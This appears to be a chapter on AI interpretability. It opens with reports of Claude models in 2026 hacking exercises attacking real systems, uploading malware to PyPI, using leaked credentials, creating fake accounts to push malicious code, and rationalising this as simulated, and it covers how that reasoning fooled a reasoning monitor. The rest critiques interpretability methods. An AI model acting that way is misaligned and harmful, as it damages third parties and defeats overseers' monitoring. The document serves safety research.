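During hacking exercises in 2026, four Claude models gained access to real systems belonging to other people. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic inferred this from their reasoning, in which they repeatedly wrote it.

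Several weeks later, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. Its new explanation was that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm.

In the most serious of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install packages. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies scanning new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. Throughout the incident, the model generally described the internet around it as simulated.

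Behavioural experiments gave the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies classified 79 percent of them as likely to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

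The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, making the internet look more obviously real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it still went outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of reruns.

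Anthropic then looked inside Mythos 5 for doubts it had not expressed. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Where the model described its environment as simulated, representations of words such as "perhaps" and "probably" were elevated at 11.6 percent of tokens, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, these descriptions indicated that the environment was real. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page, but the description mentioned a real one.

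Anthropic counted only cases where the model's surrounding text did not mention that the environment might be real. This rules out the simplest kind of text inversion, but a subtler kind remains possible. The activations presumably carried information about the web pages the model had just seen, and copies of the model usually judged such material to be real. The verbaliser might have made the same judgement, even if the model under investigation had not. Comparing the 19 percent with the rate in exercises where the internet really was simulated would help to show how often the verbaliser suggests that the environment might be real regardless.

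The evidence that the models were making excuses to continue is weaker. In follow-up interviews, Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated in 2,430 answers. Descriptions of 103 of these answers repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, for example "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the descriptions could simply reflect the text, since the model was writing a justification.

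An unreleased research model that had broken into another company's system gave similar results. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, the model indicated in 225 of 300 answers that it would not, but it continued anyway in 210 of those. The descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That comparison is reassuring only if there were many such answers. For this question, the model did not continue in only 15 of the 225. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no such sign about half the time.

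The explanation rests mostly on behaviour, but the internal readings suggest that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic considers this evidence weak. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, even though relying on written reasoning led to its mistake in July.

For Claude Opus 4.7, the behavioural experiments were enough to suggest a different explanation, that the model knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69 percent of reruns to 67. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data.

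### Monitors that read the reasoning

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an AI monitor. Anthropic gave the transcript to a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions, and it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because the reasoning claimed that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

Anthropic also tried the cyber classifiers that protect its released models on the three incidents it studied closely. It ran probe classifiers on the models' actions alone, and each classifier flagged more than 40 percent of turns in all three incidents. One flag is enough to end a session. But these classifiers detect hacking but not the reason for it, and they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. Anthropic leaves them off in hacking exercises because they would interrupt legitimate work too often.

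### The UK testing incident

In July 2026, Mythos 5 caused another incident, this time in a test that was deliberately connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

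In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the challenge as a simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team, which was outside Anthropic, reached much the same account as the company by studying the model's behaviour and written reasoning. It found similar problems in other developers' models, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

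Newer Claude models behave better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognize tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic had already compared the models in simulations based on several of these incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent. In each of these runs, the model correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake.

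This looks similar to the question about Sonnet 4.5, but the effect may go in the opposite direction. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test of its conduct, while Mythos 5 seems to have treated a simulation as a place where harmful actions didn't matter. A feature for fake content might be active in both cases, but suppressing it could make Sonnet 4.5 behave worse and Mythos 5 behave better, so a researcher who found the feature would still need to know how the model used it.

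### Comparisons, selection and access

Like most case reports, the investigation of Sonnet 4.5 has no control group. The model was trained once, so nobody can compare it with an otherwise identical model that never learned to recognise tests. Researchers can suppress that recognition as a substitute, but doing so may change other things as well.

Anthropic came closer to a controlled experiment when it looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It had left out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it worried that they made models lazy. It later gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 a broader set of these exercises and compared the result with the released model on scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the half-trained version averaged about 5.2 before the exercises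 and 2.8 after them, while the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake that probably contributed to the problem, although it has not found a single root cause. Developers can learn more about what to change from this comparison than from the internal readings, but it requires the developer's training system and a lot of computing power.

The developer also decides which cases to look for and which to publish. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. That incident was found only while the company was assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that tests AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

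A clean result can be misleading. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk. Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Its checks on the later Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in the PyPI incident. This missed warning doesn't refute the April argument, because Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had any goal beyond its assigned task. But Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

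Outsiders have limited means of checking these accounts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an external review for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's separate agreement to investigate the four incidents gives it much broader access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, which anyone can use to check the company's interpretation of the model's reasoning. Repeating the internal readings would require access to the model's activations.

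### Why two teams changed course

Investigations like these are now a large part of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. For years the team mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that it was concentrating on detecting misalignment that models do not express and tracing the causes of bad behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

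One reason for these investigations was that explaining the recent incidents often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another was that written reasoning may be becoming a less useful guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even fully visible reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did in the PyPI transcript.

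Google DeepMind's team had made its change a year earlier, for more general reasons. Nanda and colleagues wanted to work directly on problems that matter for making very capable AI safe, to choose those that suited the team's skills, and to measure progress by experiment. An earlier update in the team's series had reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. A team that aims only to understand a network can produce plausible features for a long time without learning whether they are useful. If it tries instead to detect a particular kind of misbehaviour, it can compare its method with a simple alternative, such as asking the model or reading its output, and quickly find out if the simple method works better.

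There is still a good case for the more ambitious aim of taking whole networks apart. The Sonnet 4.5 audit depended on a sparse autoencoder, a tool researchers developed largely for that purpose. A team that had worked only on the urgent problems of 2022 might not have had one. Targeted monitoring also requires knowing what to look for. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, and a monitor for deception would not necessarily have caught it.

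Full understanding would also make a negative finding much more informative. The auditors of Sonnet 4.5 found no growing features for deception, but they could not tell how much of the model their features had missed. A complete account of the network would have let them check the rest.

Goodfire still aims for AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software, and Cammarata, who works there, makes the optimistic case that most neurons are already readable. But reaching that understanding takes time, and Anthropic released several generations of models in the 15 months after Sonnet 4.5. A complete explanation of one model would help with the next only if much of it carried over. Olah and colleagues' early finding that similar features appear in different networks gives some reason to expect this, but similar features can still lead to different behaviour. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1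 may well share most of their features, yet one took severely harmful actions far more often than the other.

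## Tests of the methods themselves

### A chip that engineers understand

Researchers who probe or patch a language model usually have no known explanation of how it works to check their results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying the methods of brain science to the MOS 6502, a simple, well-understood chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated the chip and recorded all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

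"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running three video games. In one experiment, the researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong performs some simple operation, such as part of an addition, that the game happened to use. The usual logic of such experiments would mislabel it a Donkey Kong transistor.

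Recordings were misleading too. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them directly helped set it. A search for patterns across all the transistors did better, picking out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the researchers still learned little about how the chip processes information.

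Jonas and Kording had much the same full access to the chip that researchers have to a neural network, but the methods didn't give them the concepts an engineer would use to explain the chip, such as registers (small stores for numbers) and adders. Someone still has to work out which groups of parts belong together and what they do.

This was a rather hard test of the methods because starting a video game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can come closer to this with language models by comparing two prompts that differ in one word. They can also predict a particular new answer before they intervene, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California, whereas nobody could have made a comparable prediction from the label "Donkey Kong transistor".

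### Networks that have learned nothing

A tool that finds meaningful structure in a trained network should find much less in one with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size.

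A separate language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder and used them to judge which highlighted tokens activated each feature, a common way to score how interpretable features are. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave every token a fresh list of random numbers each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

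The likely explanation is that text already has the structure an autoencoder detects. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for the word "serendipitous", and a description of that feature will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many tokens each feature responds to. They measured it with entropy,

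H = −(sum of p × log₂ p)

where p is each token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if the features become more abstract. In the random ones it generally stayed lower.

So the scores are poor evidence that training produced a feature, but the features may still be real. An earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models found that such scores separated trained networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap between the two in their smallest models. The result also barely weakens findings based on interventions, such as changing an answer by replacing one feature with another.

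*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and counting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. The title refers to a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead fish. For probes, this check removed some false discoveries and made many effects look much smaller. The chess researchers who probed AlphaZero had already made the same comparison with an untrained copy. The 2025 paper calls passing the check "a low bar", because a finding can be clearly stronger in the trained network and still be a wrong account of how that network works.

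### Patches that create an effect

Patching is supposed to show that a network uses what a probe has found. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching along a single direction can mislead. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0×h₁ + 2×h₂ + 1×h₃

The third neuron holds x and is the only one that affects the output. The first also holds x, but the rest of the network doesn't use its value. The second would affect the output if it were active, but it is always zero.

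Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run where it was 5. Patching the third neuron correctly changes the output to 5. The researcher then patches along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The two runs differ by 4 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, so this patch adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 5, because 2×2 + 1 = 5. The patch used a difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second, which is normally silent. The result therefore wrongly suggests that these two neurons carry the input to the output.

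Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. In their test, a sentence introduces Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, so that patching it would make the model answer "John". The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, where 100 percent means that the model on average favours neither name.

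| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in one layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that nothing reads | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the neuron direction's effect depends on a part that cannot affect the output on its own. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect when such a part is removed, and it matches earlier findings about the circuit.

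Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check would also reject the right answer. In the three-neuron example, part of the third neuron's direction lies along combinations of neurons whose effects cancel out before the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this standard, the one neuron that produces the output would count as an illusion. They also argue that if only 4.2 percent of answers switch, the method has failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several parts may contribute to an answer, so one part can matter without switching the answer on its own.

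Wu and colleagues are right that the check can reject a real mechanism, but it is still odd that patching one direction had such a large effect when patching the entire layer did nothing useful. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this comparison as the test. Copying a whole state from one run to another involves no training, so its effect comes from the network. If a trained direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the rest of the state must have an opposing effect.

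In Tanyel and Ayvaz's main example, a small Qwen model judges a film review. Copying one trained direction changes the model's answer three times as much as copying the whole final state. The effects of the parts roughly add up, so if the whole state has an effect of 1 and the direction has an effect of 3, the rest of the state contributes about −2. The usual training method selects directions like this because it rewards a direction for having as large an effect as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. They found this in fourteen models. Researchers can make the same comparison with any trained patch, and they should treat an unusually large effect as a warning, not as especially good evidence.

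### Parts that compensate

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 2 only if the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 1, so the researcher underestimates that head's contribution by two thirds.

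Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across several model families and sizes, but it was only partial. The amount also varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and sometimes exceeded the loss. A researcher therefore can't correct for it by multiplying every effect by the same number.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main circuit and then looks for parts that have become important because they compensate for the loss. Researchers can add these backups to their account of the circuit.

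*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that later parts of the network were already offsetting the ablated part, and that ablation exposes this offset rather than triggering a repair. For example, a head might add 4 to a score while a later part subtracts half of whatever the head adds, for a net contribution of 2. Ablating the head removes both the 4 and the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2 and the later part appears to have made up the difference. If so, compensation would be easier to predict, because researchers could measure the offset by turning the head down gradually instead of removing it.

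Conclusions about neurons can also depend on what replaces their activations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case where setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than substituting their activations from another input.

### Two circuits for one logic gate

Even when every test succeeds, another explanation may pass the same tests. An exclusive-or gate shows how. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network has four neurons:

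p = ReLU(a − b)

q = ReLU(b − a)

s = ReLU(a + b)

t = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Its output is 0.5p + 0.5q + 0.5s − t, and it answers "yes" if this is above 0.25.

| a, b | p, q, s, t | Full network | Only p and q | Only s and t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit made of p and q gives the right answer every time by checking for "a without b" or "b without a". The circuit made of s and t is also right every time, but it checks for "at least one, and not both". The circuits share no neurons and use different algorithms. A researcher who ablated either circuit alone would conclude that its neurons don't matter.

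Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive-or, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, because a neuron's activations can be divided into "true" and "false" in different places, and many combinations of these choices fit together. In the table above, for example, s takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Counting both 1 and 2 as true makes it an "or" gate, while counting only 2 as true makes it an "and" gate.

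They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two algorithms and found both, in a total of 159 places.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging because a language model uses the same parts for many tasks.

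Several papers have since found the problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, in general, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

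The level of detail also affects what researchers find. In five models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components varied little between examples or tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation need not be the only one if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) supports this view, since the different circuits it found in models of up to 1.4 billion weights were functionally interchangeable.

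That reply works well if the goal is to predict behaviour on familiar inputs, but less well if the goal is to remove a harmful ability, because deleting one circuit would leave the others. Explanations that agree on familiar inputs can also disagree on new ones. If both inputs to the exclusive-or network are 0.5, the full network and the circuit made of s and t both output 0.5 and answer "yes", but the circuit made of p and q outputs 0 and answers "no".

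### Finding any algorithm in any network

To look for a chosen algorithm in a network, researchers need a translation that maps each pattern of activations to values of the algorithm's variables. They test the translation by changing a variable in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checking that both give the same answer. Most studies allow only linear translations, in which each variable corresponds to one or more directions in activation space.

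Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that restriction, a perfect translation exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it, under a few further assumptions. The most important are that every input produces a different pattern of activations in each layer, that activations in each layer could produce any possible answer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

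The translation can do this because it can act as a lookup table. Suppose one neuron's activation is 3.1 for the inputs (0, 0), 4.7 for (0, 1), 5.2 for (1, 0) and 9.0 for (1, 1). A translation could map 3.1 and 9.0 to "the inputs match" and the other two values to "they differ". It would always be right, but the comparison would happen in the table. To pass the intervention test, the table must also supply replacement activations that lead to the required answers, which it can do if there is no limit on its complexity.

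Sutter and colleagues also trained complex translations to test whether this happens in practice. On a task like the one with Mary and John, they matched an algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. In a small network that judges whether pairs of inputs are equal, linear translations had suggested that certain information became harder to manipulate in the last layer, but that pattern disappeared with more powerful translations.

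*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the proof but argues that a good explanation must also predict what a system will do in new circumstances. If a model has a general method for checking whether a price lies between two others, the same account should work when the prices change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. A lookup table built from the first set of prices wouldn't cover the second. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee a translation that works on new inputs. They also found that only a complex translation could match the algorithm to an untrained Pythia model, while a linear one came close once the model had finished training.

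Even with a simple, linear translation, which seems the sensible kind to prefer, a method can pass an intervention test and still describe a connection that the model never uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a researcher who wants to show that a model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb, writing "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent model does this, but its activations may include one direction that differs between men and women and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A patch along a direction halfway between the two will turn a difference in gender into a change of verb, much as in the three-neuron example. The team found false features of this kind in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

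### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

One way to choose among rival circuits is to take the smallest, but finding it can take a huge amount of computation. Each part of a network is either in a circuit or out of it, so a network with 20 parts has about a million possible circuits. A network with 300 parts has about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the problem of finding circuits in a neural network are intractable. No known method, even one that avoids checking every possible circuit, is fast in every case, and probably none exists. Some versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer would do. They also found that some more modest questions about circuits are tractable.

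These proofs concern the worst case, and real networks may be easier. Researchers can also accept a weaker result, for example by removing one part at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the answers unchanged, and stopping when no further single removal works. With 300 parts and a fixed set of inputs, this takes at most 45,150 checks. But the result depends on which part they remove first. In the exclusive-or network, removing p first leaves s and t, while removing s first leaves p and q.

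Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would settle which explanation is right. An explanation with one extra neuron isn't obviously wrong, and in their experiments, selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

A tool with all these faults could still be useful, so Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) compared how well autoencoder features and an ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples.

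The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature didn't fit even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features did, but it was noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders specifically on conversations closed only about half of this gap. The result is disappointing because one hope for autoencoders was that features corresponding to real concepts would work better in new situations than a probe that might have relied on accidental patterns in the training data.

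*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result when it compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 113 datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

However, the researchers in both comparisons had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model may not know what to label. The auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, couldn't have used a probe to produce their list of features that had grown more active. Autoencoders therefore seem a poor choice for monitoring a known problem but a reasonable one for finding possible problems, which an investigator can then check by training a probe or testing the model's behaviour.

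### How much to expect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set the best-known target for the field in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and compared the eventual goal to a brain scan that would reveal tendencies such as deception or seeking power. He was confident that such a scan is possible within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would arrive first. The scan would also be subject to Karnofsky's warning that selecting models by an internal detector can produce models that merely look safe.

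Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and worked on several of the studies above, replied to hopes of this kind a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues that no current line of research, whether it examines internals or behaviour, is likely to provide very reliable safeguards against a deceptive system more capable than people. The main difficulty is proving that a system is not deceptive. Researchers can investigate further if a tool finds a deceptive plan, but a tool that finds nothing may have missed a plan in the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct, or in a form that nobody thought to look for. He still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several, because an imperfect method is useful if it catches problems that the others miss.

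Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles suggest, because a method could detect most problems without coming close to guaranteeing that a particular model has none. But deliberate deception is the problem that behavioural tests are most likely to miss, so a scan that missed it too would be disappointing, even if it found most other problems.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a decade of work on explaining networks piece by piece has produced little of practical use. They describe a series of methods, including sparse autoencoders, that attracted great interest and then disappointed. They think this should be expected with complex systems, because the behaviour of a model with hundreds of billions of weights may not reduce to a mechanism short enough for a person to understand. Weather forecasters, similarly,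 do not track individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put more effort into studying large-scale patterns of activations and how to control them.

The results on rival circuits and on the computation needed to search for them support part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case, particularly against the hope of one complete and unique explanation. But people can learn something useful about a network without explaining all of it, as the examples of planned rhyme in a couplet and of wrong multiple-choice answers under harm pressure show. The alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend also involves looking inside networks, by finding directions and steering along them, so the problems with random networks and misleading interventions apply to it too.
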